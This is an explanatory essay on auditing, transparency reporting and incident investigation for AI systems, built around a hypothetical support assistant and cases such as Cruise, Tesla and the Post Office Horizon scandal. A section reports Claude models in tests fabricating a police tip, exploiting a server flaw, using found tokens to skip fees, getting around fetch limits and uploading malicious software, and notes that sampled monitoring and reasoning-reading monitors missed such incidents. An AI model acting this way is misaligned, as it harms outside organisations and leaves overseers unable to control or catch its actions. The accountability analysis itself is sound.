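An auditor who is paid by ACME and hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Lam and colleagues describe a similar weakness in New York, where companies can shop around for an easy auditor and an audit firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business. Their admission is more credible because they work in that market themselves.

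Some remedies come from accounting, such as disclosing financial ties, limiting how much income an auditor takes from one client, banning auditors from selling consulting to clients they audit, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these are enough and want research on other sources of payment, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well any of these models works, and Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of them.

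An auditor paid by someone other than the company still depends on the company for access, and may lose access to the next model after publishing a harsh finding. Only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would remove this pressure to soften findings.

### Records that the company chose to keep

Auditors can test only the monitoring records that ACME chooses to create. The two proposals differ on how far auditors should go beyond ACME's own evidence. Lam and colleagues prefer to have the company run the tests and the auditor verify them, partly because auditors who run their own tests may lack the detachment to judge them critically. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and methods instead of confirming the company's choices.

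For monitoring records, direct testing by the auditor is safer. Lam and colleagues accept that it may guard better against rubber-stamping, and a second auditor could review the first one's tests. An auditor with direct access can query the raw logs, send test tickets and compare ACME's totals with its supplier's invoices. Brundage and colleagues add random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

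Direct access narrows the gap but does not close it, because no set of records can prove that it is complete. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a clean report at either level offers little reassurance to a client who suspects ACME of fraud.

### Scarce auditors and empty procedures

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. Demand for such assessors is likely to grow, partly because Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Many people with the right knowledge own shares in the companies they would examine. A proposed rule would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

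Accreditation with several grades and specialisms could ease the shortage. A lead auditor could then hire accredited experts in fields such as biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the whole audit. ISAE 3000 already allows this if the auditor understands the expert's field well enough to evaluate the work. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the new edition of ISO 19011, explains how to judge auditors' competence. But it was written for audits of how an organisation manages itself, including the AI management systems that companies certify to ISO/IEC 42001, so an accrediting body cannot use it to decide how much an auditor should know about language models.

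The shortage is less serious for monitoring records than for tests of dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues expect the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors to transfer well to logging, access controls and incident response. ACME's auditor needs to understand sampling and scanners, but not how to train a frontier model.

Even with plenty of qualified auditors, audits could still lack substance. Under New York's law, an employer complies if its hiring tool had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public, whatever the results. US inspectors have repeatedly criticised financial auditors for working through checklists in a way that can miss serious problems.

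Those inspectors belong to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. The board's record suggests that oversight exposes poor audits more reliably than it prevents them. Lam and colleagues also cite the accounting scholar Michael Power's "regress of mistrust", in which people have to trust the auditors instead of the company, and the auditors then need auditing themselves.

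An overseer could limit that regress by testing auditors on cases with known answers. It could plant 50 mishandled alerts in a year of alert records, give the records to each audit firm, and publish how many of the 50 each firm found.

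## What published monitoring reports let outsiders see

Few of ACME's customers will ever read the log or an auditor's notes. They can read only what ACME publishes, which might be a statement on its website such as "In July, 99.7% of the drafts we checked contained no personal data." That statement would rest on real records, since the scanner flagged 30 of the 10,000 drafts in ACME's sample. But ACME has to select, aggregate, redact and explain those records to produce it, and readers lose some information at each step.

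ACME chooses to report leaks of personal data because it already scans for them. It leaves out the nine July tickets on which the assistant used the wrong customer's order, so readers don't know to ask about that failure.

A monthly rate combines thousands of drafts into one figure, so it would be the same whether the leaks were spread evenly over the month or all came from one client's tickets on one afternoon.

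Redaction removes the clients' names and, if ACME follows ETSI's example, the details of the scan. Those details include the scanner's 60 per cent detection rate, which outsiders need to work out that the true leak rate was probably nearer 0.5 per cent, or about 775 of July's 155,000 drafts.

The explanation then overstates the result, because some drafts that passed the scan contained personal data. The line also describes drafts rather than the replies customers receive. If support agents stopped 80 per cent of real leaks, as they did with planted ones, about 155 replies containing personal data went out in July.

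### Which reader gets which document

ETSI lists different documents for five kinds of reader. Applied to ticket 48213, the list works out roughly like this:

| Reader | Documents | What they would show about the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including design decisions and version history | The whole chain from the failed lookup to the reply |
| Body that assesses conformity | Rules matched to tests, test protocols, results, audit logs | The same chain, if the audit logs cover the ticket |
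| Regulator | Conformity status, deviations in risk, the legal requirements that apply | That the assistant was "conformant" in July |
| Operator | Dashboards and alerts | Nothing, because no alert fired |
| Affected person | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety | Nothing |

The regulator's documents include a status but no logs, so a regulator who doubts the status has to ask for more. The public summaries don't have to cover privacy, which is the subject of ACME's only requirement.

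One summary also can't meet the needs of everyone outside the company. The person whose phone number leaked needs to know what happened on a single ticket, while a journalist or a shop choosing a supplier needs rates across all tickets and should not see that person's number.

### Counts and their denominators

Developers of large models publish several kinds of figures from real use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) sorts conversations with its model Claude by subject. OpenAI worked with a Harvard economist on a study of ChatGPT using the company's internal data (Harvard, 2025). Anthropic also publishes half-yearly figures on banned accounts and child safety in its "transparency hub".

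| Report | What it counts | Period | Denominator | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, elections | Conversations by subject | One week in 2026 | 250,000 conversations | No, Anthropic holds the conversations |
| OpenAI, use of ChatGPT | Messages by purpose, and users | Up to July 2025 | Messages; the world's adults | Only the outside co-author, on OpenAI's data |
| OpenAI, mental health | Users and messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | A week in 2025 | Weekly users; messages | No |
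| Anthropic, bans | Accounts banned, appeals, bans overturned | Six months | None | Users can confirm only their own bans |
| Anthropic, child safety | Reports to a US clearing house | Six months | None | Partly, because the clearing house has the reports |

A figure is much more useful with a clear denominator, but if the event is rare, the estimate may still rest on very few cases. Anthropic found that 0.51 per cent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and that about 0.002 per cent broke its election rules. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002 per cent would be only five conversations, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.0006 to 0.005 per cent. The figure also covers only the consumer app, and an organised campaign might instead connect its own software to the model.

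*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about effects on mental health. OpenAI's figures also show that a reported rate depends on whether it counts users or messages. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 per cent of messages contained any sign of suicidal thoughts. The share of users is higher despite the narrower definition, because one such conversation is enough to count a user who sent hundreds of other messages that week.

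About 29 per cent of ChatGPT use is for practical guidance, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. This is a share of messages, which gives heavy users more weight, so the share of users who want practical guidance may differ. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's figures, which are shares of conversations.

The child safety figures are easier to check. For January to June 2026, Anthropic lists 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known material, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerned other offences such as grooming. These categories add up to 14,825, 254 short of the total, and the page gives no reason for the gap. The centre has its own copies of the reports and publishes yearly counts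 by company, so readers can compare its figures with Anthropic's.

Reports on organised misuse mostly describe cases. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, a count that excludes any it missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals covertly collecting a model's answers on an industrial scale to copy its abilities. It reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data they collect by 90 to 99 per cent. To judge that claim, an outsider would need the amounts collected before and after, and an estimate of how much collection Anthropic failed to detect.

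The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers. It found more public information than ever on how people use AI and on possible effects on jobs. But the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown, as is the prevalence of most misuse other than child abuse material.

### Eleven million banned accounts

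*Public Data*, a No AI Lockout page that collects official figures on account restrictions, includes a row on Anthropic's bans. The bans are given as a count without a denominator, which limits what readers can learn from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 | Anthropic |
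| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 | Anthropic |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 | No AI Lockout |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 | Anthropic |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. It is tempting to conclude that misuse did too. Leaving mistaken bans aside, however,

accounts banned = accounts that break the rules × share of them that the company catches

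Anthropic publishes only the left-hand side. Each row below uses invented figures that produce 1.45 million bans in late 2025 and 11.4 million in early 2026:

| Explanation | Rule-breaking accounts, late 2025 | Share caught | Rule-breaking accounts, early 2026 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More misuse | 2.9 million | 50% | 22.8 million | 50% |
| Better detection | 14.5 million | 10% | 14.5 million | 79% |
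| Less misuse, much better detection | 29 million | 5% | 14.25 million | 80% |

In the last row misuse falls by half while bans rise eightfold.

There are other possible explanations. Claude may have had more users, and the hub gives no total number of accounts. The hub also listed only the usage policy as grounds for bans in August 2025, but by July 2026 it had added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or may only have described the same ones more fully. Finally, distillers often work through networks of fraudulent accounts, so one group that opens a new account after every ban could add thousands to the total.

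The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, which could reflect a less accurate detector, more generous reviewers or a change in who appeals. Outsiders can't apply the 11 per cent success rate to all bans and conclude that Anthropic banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans and people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent.

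Anthropic could narrow down why bans rose by running its late-2025 detectors on the early-2026 traffic. If the old detectors would have banned 1.6 million accounts, most of the rise came from new detectors or rules. If they would have banned ten million, there were probably far more rule-breaking accounts. This test would understate misuse if offenders had learned to evade the old detectors, so Anthropic should also have people review a random sample of accounts from each period under the same rules.

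### Studying conversations without reading them

Random samples of conversations raise a privacy problem. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's early response, a system of the same name. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, without including personal details. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the summaries for private information. Staff see only the groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

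Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and this year let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each chose their own questions to study in about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

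The outsiders could not read any of the conversations with Claude. They could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the real data. Such errors are hard to catch without reading the original conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) is unusually open about what the data leave out. The pilot excluded all business customers. Staff then altered or removed 1.8 to 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study, covering 3 to 4.3 per cent of conversations. They kept most descriptions of misuse, but not those that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also dropped one question from the Oxford data because its wording had probably produced misleading results.

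Anthropic warns researchers against using the group descriptions to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, so ordinary guidance on a legal question can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, including one for "nothing notable".

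More privacy generally means less detail about rare events. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's data and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. The most serious misuse is often rare, so a higher minimum hides it first. With a minimum of 50 users, for example, a group of five conversations that broke election rules would disappear from the data, while a group of 5,000 people asking for recipes would stay.

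The protections are also less certain than the audit might suggest. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats that such layered protections can leak private details, and it disputes that Anthropic's audit rules this out. It contrasts Clio with Urania, a system with formal privacy guarantees. Such guarantees put a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results, usually through added random noise. The noise also obscures rare events, because noise of about ten conversations hardly changes a count of 5,000 but makes a count of five meaningless.

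### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares what developers disclose. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public sources with an AI agent's help. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

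The average score was 41 out of 100. These are some of the results, with the three groups of indicators closest to monitoring:

| Company | Total | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 86% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
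| Average of all 13 | 41 | 25% | 29% | 43% |

The monitoring scores are easy to misread because a company could score 100 per cent without publishing how often its model causes harm. The indicators cover topics such as rewards for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside testers, and procedures for reporting security and misuse incidents.

High scores for usage data also need careful reading, because a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, say they lack key information about how their customers use the models. That admission is honest and deserves a point, but readers still don't get the data. No company in the index gives detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, so outsiders can't compare any company's ban figures with its total usage.

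The average was 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the fall since then as a decline in transparency. Some of the fall probably comes from a harder test, because 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. Falling participation is clearer evidence of a decline. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) records that 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, and 30 per cent in 2025.

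### Reasons for withholding data

Wan and colleagues give legal risk as one reason companies withhold information. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and a published account of a model's risks could help a customer who sues over harm. Competition is another reason, especially for computing resources. Both reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why IBM scores 95 and others 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference is a matter of choice. IBM's business customers take on the risks of a model they build into their products, so they probably ask harder questions than people who use a chatbot at home.

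Security is a good reason to withhold the exact method of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of attacks. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclose enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the index's point for it.

Many businesses want contracts under which a developer keeps none of their data, which makes misuse hard to detect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a compromise in which the data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. A public count of misuse among business customers might then depend on records that Anthropic doesn't hold.

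Outsiders can learn almost nothing from some published figures. For example, Anthropic reports that it received between 0 and 99 US national security requests in 2024, so a reader can't tell whether it received any.

### Tiers, vetted researchers and common definitions

Tiered disclosure gives each reader as much information as that reader can safely have. ETSI's list is one version. It suits ACME, which could show an auditor the tickets, give clients their own leak rates, and publish the overall leak rate with the scanner's detection rate. But companies may disclose information privately and neglect public disclosure. Partnership on AI sees voluntary commitments and recent laws moving towards private disclosure, and argues that this cannot create trust by itself.

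Vetted researchers could check some of what the public can't see. Anthropic's pilot limited the company's right of review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic picked groups it already knew, drew the samples, supplied the model that read the conversations, and decided what to withhold. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying of companies' usage data, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations. Outsiders can use such a collection to challenge a company's account of what people ask for, but not to count banned accounts.

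Common definitions would make reports comparable. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* recommends reporting use by place, sector and purpose. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) already follows EU-prescribed templates for some features of Claude. A similar template for bans could require the number of active accounts, a separate count of bans for each rule broken, and the date of any change in detectors. This would make Anthropic's next ban figure much easier to interpret, although estimating the misuse Anthropic missed would still require a random sample.

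## Using records to reconstruct incidents and assign responsibility

On 5 August 2025, ACME receives a complaint that a reply sent three weeks earlier to the customer behind ticket 48213 contained a stranger's phone number. A published leak rate doesn't show why the number was there or who has to fix the problem, so someone has to work backwards from the complaint.

### The steps of an investigation

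| Step | What ACME does for ticket 48213 | Missing record that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Suspends automatic deletion and copies the log, the draft and the stored order | The draft, if the software has already deleted it |
| Fix the version and configuration | Finds system 1.4, model m-0620 and configuration c-93 | The configuration identifier, without which ACME may examine the wrong settings |
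| Build the timeline | Puts the lookup, timeout, fallback, draft and reply in order | The fallback entry, or the trace number that joins it to the others |
| Identify who could have acted | Finds who sent the reply and who approved the fallback | The approval, or individual logins |
| Test the causal account | Reruns the ticket with and without the stored order | The original message, or access to the old model |
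| Record the remedy | Links the repair to the incident, its tests and its approver | The change record, without which nobody can tell whether the repair went live |

ACME should preserve the records first, because its retention rule continues to delete them during the investigation. The software would delete the scan evidence for 15 July on 11 January 2026, without anyone intending to hide it. ACME also has to ask its model supplier to keep any copies the supplier holds. It should do both before engineers start a repair, since a restart can overwrite what they need to examine. Ideally, someone outside the support department holds the copies, because that department's decisions are under investigation.

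The fourth step takes the most judgement. The log records staff-17 as the sender of the draft, but the manager who approved the use of stored orders could also have prevented the leak, as could any engineer who knew that lookups were timing out. Whether staff-17 could have noticed the wrong number depends on what was on the screen. If the review page showed the draft without the customer's own phone number beside it, even a careful reader might not have known the number was wrong. The log entries don't include the page's layout, so ACME would need the version history of its review software to check this.

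### Dividing responsibility between companies

ACME builds the assistant and runs the support desk, so it is both provider and deployer. In many systems these are separate organisations, and Ojewale and colleagues point out that failures emerge at the boundaries between them. In their hospital scenario, a vendor adapts another company's model to make a note-drafting assistant. The hospital's leaders approve a limited rollout in adult primary care, and clinicians agree to check every draft. When follow-up care is delayed, each party can blame another.

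| Party | Possible failing | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | Knew of a relevant fault and did not warn the vendor | Test results and notices to customers |
| Provider (the vendor) | Released a version that left out follow-up advice | Evaluation results and release approval |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Extended the rollout without a new risk assessment | Approval for the extension |
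| User (the clinician) | Signed the note without reading it | The draft, the edits and the final note |

Several of these failings may have occurred together. The records can establish what each party did and knew, but someone still has to decide how much each failing mattered. For example, if the hospital gave clinicians 30 seconds per note, a clinician's failure to read one is partly the hospital's responsibility.

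### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent a false tip to a website that collects information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed that the sender had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model had made up the sighting, and the page contained no description of the killer.

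Anthropic had set Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to the company's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October with other cases from its tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data protected by an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages.

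Bot Mutiny describes several of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's scientific tool, so it found a script on the server that returned any file on request. It used the script to get the script's source code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and sent requests directly to the server behind it. While working on a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee.

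Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the real-world impact was minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents readers from asking most of those organisations whether they agree about the impact.

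The police case is easier to check because the police had a record separate from Anthropic's. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the message in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it. They confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never sent to investigators. Anthropic's account and the police records therefore agree on the submission and on what happened afterwards.

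The police could hardly have made the connection themselves, because Claude had left the name and contact fields empty. If the request had carried a cryptographic signature, as requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent do, the website could have identified it as an AI agent's request on the night it arrived.

### Why the police learned of it 81 days later

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say Anthropic told them nine days later, on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic found the tip.

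A likely cause is that Anthropic did not review every test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) concedes that Anthropic's monitoring work had "missed" evaluations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A complete transcript of the tip could therefore have been in storage for weeks without any person or software examining it.

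A reviewer also has to know what to look for. Someone checking only whether Claude had followed its instructions might not have flagged the false tip, because the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic's searches that summer concentrated on more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident.

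It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A false tip involves no break-in, so a search for break-ins could easily miss it.

Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. A review was needed to explain the tip, but a short warning on 28 September would have let the police check at once whether anyone was acting on it.

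The police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". They saw no sign of a breach of their systems, but said the company must strengthen its safeguards so that its models do not affect city systems without the city's knowledge. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the company's tests, its new tools blocked every case in the report, but these results are less informative about how the tools would handle unexpected cases.

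### Testing an explanation

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. It thinks Claude was only producing example content in the police case and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says this view may change. Anthropic's experience with the break-ins is a reason to treat any early explanation as provisional.

All four break-ins happened in test environments from the same outside partner. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this account and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

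The transcripts allowed a better test, called resampling. Researchers restarted each model from a point in its logged run, changed the evidence it received, and observed what it did next.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository for the programming language Python, and 15 systems installed it. In reruns of the incident, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a sincere belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what it did. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

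An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it continued. The original log covered only one run, so anyone who read it alone would have concluded that the model was safer than it was.

Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to also treat the environment as simulated. Investigators who use a model to summarise an incident run the same risk, so they should have it judge the actions separately from the explanation given for them.

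Responsibility for the break-ins is also shared. The partner could have closed the connection. Anthropic could have stated which systems were out of bounds, checked the environment and watched the runs, but it admits that it relied largely on the environment's configuration. It now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor tests as they run. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

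### When the company holds the evidence

Anthropic found and disclosed the false tip itself. In two cases involving cars, the data existed but outsiders had trouble getting it or learning what it contained.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

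Cruise had video of all this. It said it played the full video to California's motor vehicle department the next day. The department said it saw only the part up to the first stop, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, concluded that staff had tried to show the whole video but had connection problems, and that they had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator also left out the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

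The recording itself was good enough. If Cruise had handed over the file with a written list of the car's movements, nobody would have had to argue about what was visible on a video call.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the data was missing. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

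Within minutes of the collision, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the data. An expert working for them then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. The traces mattered because they gave the victims a record that Tesla did not control.

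In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The snapshot helped experts reconstruct what the car had detected, but the records did not determine how to divide responsibility. To do that, the jury had to weigh the conduct of a distracted driver against that of a company that let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

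### When courts trust the computer

In the British Post Office cases, the company that held the records was also the accuser. From 1999, branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. By 2015, courts across the UK had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

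In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. Some of the transactions they inserted could look as if the sub-postmaster had made them. An entry under someone's login was therefore weak evidence that they had made it.

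English law made these errors harder to expose. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission argued that it was impractical and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong input. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records that showed Horizon was faulty. Seema Misra, who was jailed in 2010, had asked for more disclosure about Horizon and had not received it. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

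Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption between January and April 2025, and the presumption was still law when the consultation closed. The consultation covered only criminal cases, and it distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device only records, such as a text message. That distinction is sensible, because without it people might have to prove that a phone works before showing a court a message. It would be harder to apply to ACME's log, which records when a reply was sent and also contains a scanner's judgement about whether the reply leaked data.

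In 2021 the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its operator manages them. The same rule would suit AI logs. If ACME accused staff-17 of adding the phone number, staff-17 would need to see the scanner's error rates, the history of failed lookups and a list of everyone who could write to the log.

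### Disclosure under the EU's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.

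If a manufacturer fails to comply with a court order to produce evidence, such as a collision snapshot, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, so millions of unexplained log entries may not be enough.

The customer whose phone number leaked would probably have to use data protection law. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not a privacy breach alone.

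The duty covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company that logged almost nothing can truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. The directive partly closes this possible loophole by letting courts presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured person must still show that the presumed defect or causal link is likely.

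Companies with good products gain from keeping complete logs, but those with bad products may gain from keeping few. Suppose that complete logs settle every claim correctly, and that with incomplete logs courts find a defect in half of all claims, whether or not there was one. If a company's product was at fault in 20 claims out of 100, the company would lose 20 with complete logs and 50 with incomplete ones. If the product was at fault in 80, the company would lose 80 with complete logs and 50 with incomplete ones.

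A separate duty to log would remove most of that choice. The directive supports such duties by allowing a product to be presumed defective if it lacks the means to record its operation where the law requires them. But a product can have those means and still record very little, so the law also has to specify what the log must contain.

### A traceable act and an answerable person

According to Ojewale and colleagues, accountability requires not only records but also identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. An investigation that ends with "Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the form" identifies what submitted the form, but not who can answer for it. Anthropic can retrain or withdraw the model, but the model cannot compensate anyone or explain why a test used randomly selected live websites.

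The power to demand answers comes from outside the log. California could suspend Cruise's permits, and the Florida jury could order Tesla to pay damages. By contrast, leading technology executives signed an agreement at the White House in September to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", ABC News reports.

A contract can give an investigator some power to ask questions. METR is investigating the four break-ins under an eight-week agreement with Anthropic, which the two can agree to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. It can therefore ask why nobody noticed the open connection, but it cannot impose fines.

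The customer in ticket 48213 has no such agreement with ACME. Even if the log identifies the faulty fallback, the manager who approved it and the person who sent the reply, ACME can still answer the complaint with just a two-line apology.

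## What laws require

Few laws oblige ACME to show anyone its log, which is partly why it can answer the complaint about ticket 48213 with an apology. Under the GDPR, a company must tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also keep a record of every breach, however small. If the client shop decides how to use its customers' data and ACME only handles the data on its behalf, the shop must meet the 72-hour deadline, and ACME must tell the shop about the breach without undue delay. These rules don't require ACME to show how the assistant behaves on other tickets.

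Laws on AI require broader evidence, but mostly about systems other than support-ticket assistants. The EU AI Act doesn't class these assistants as high-risk. It limits its duties on logs and post-market monitoring to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or perform a safety function in a medical device.

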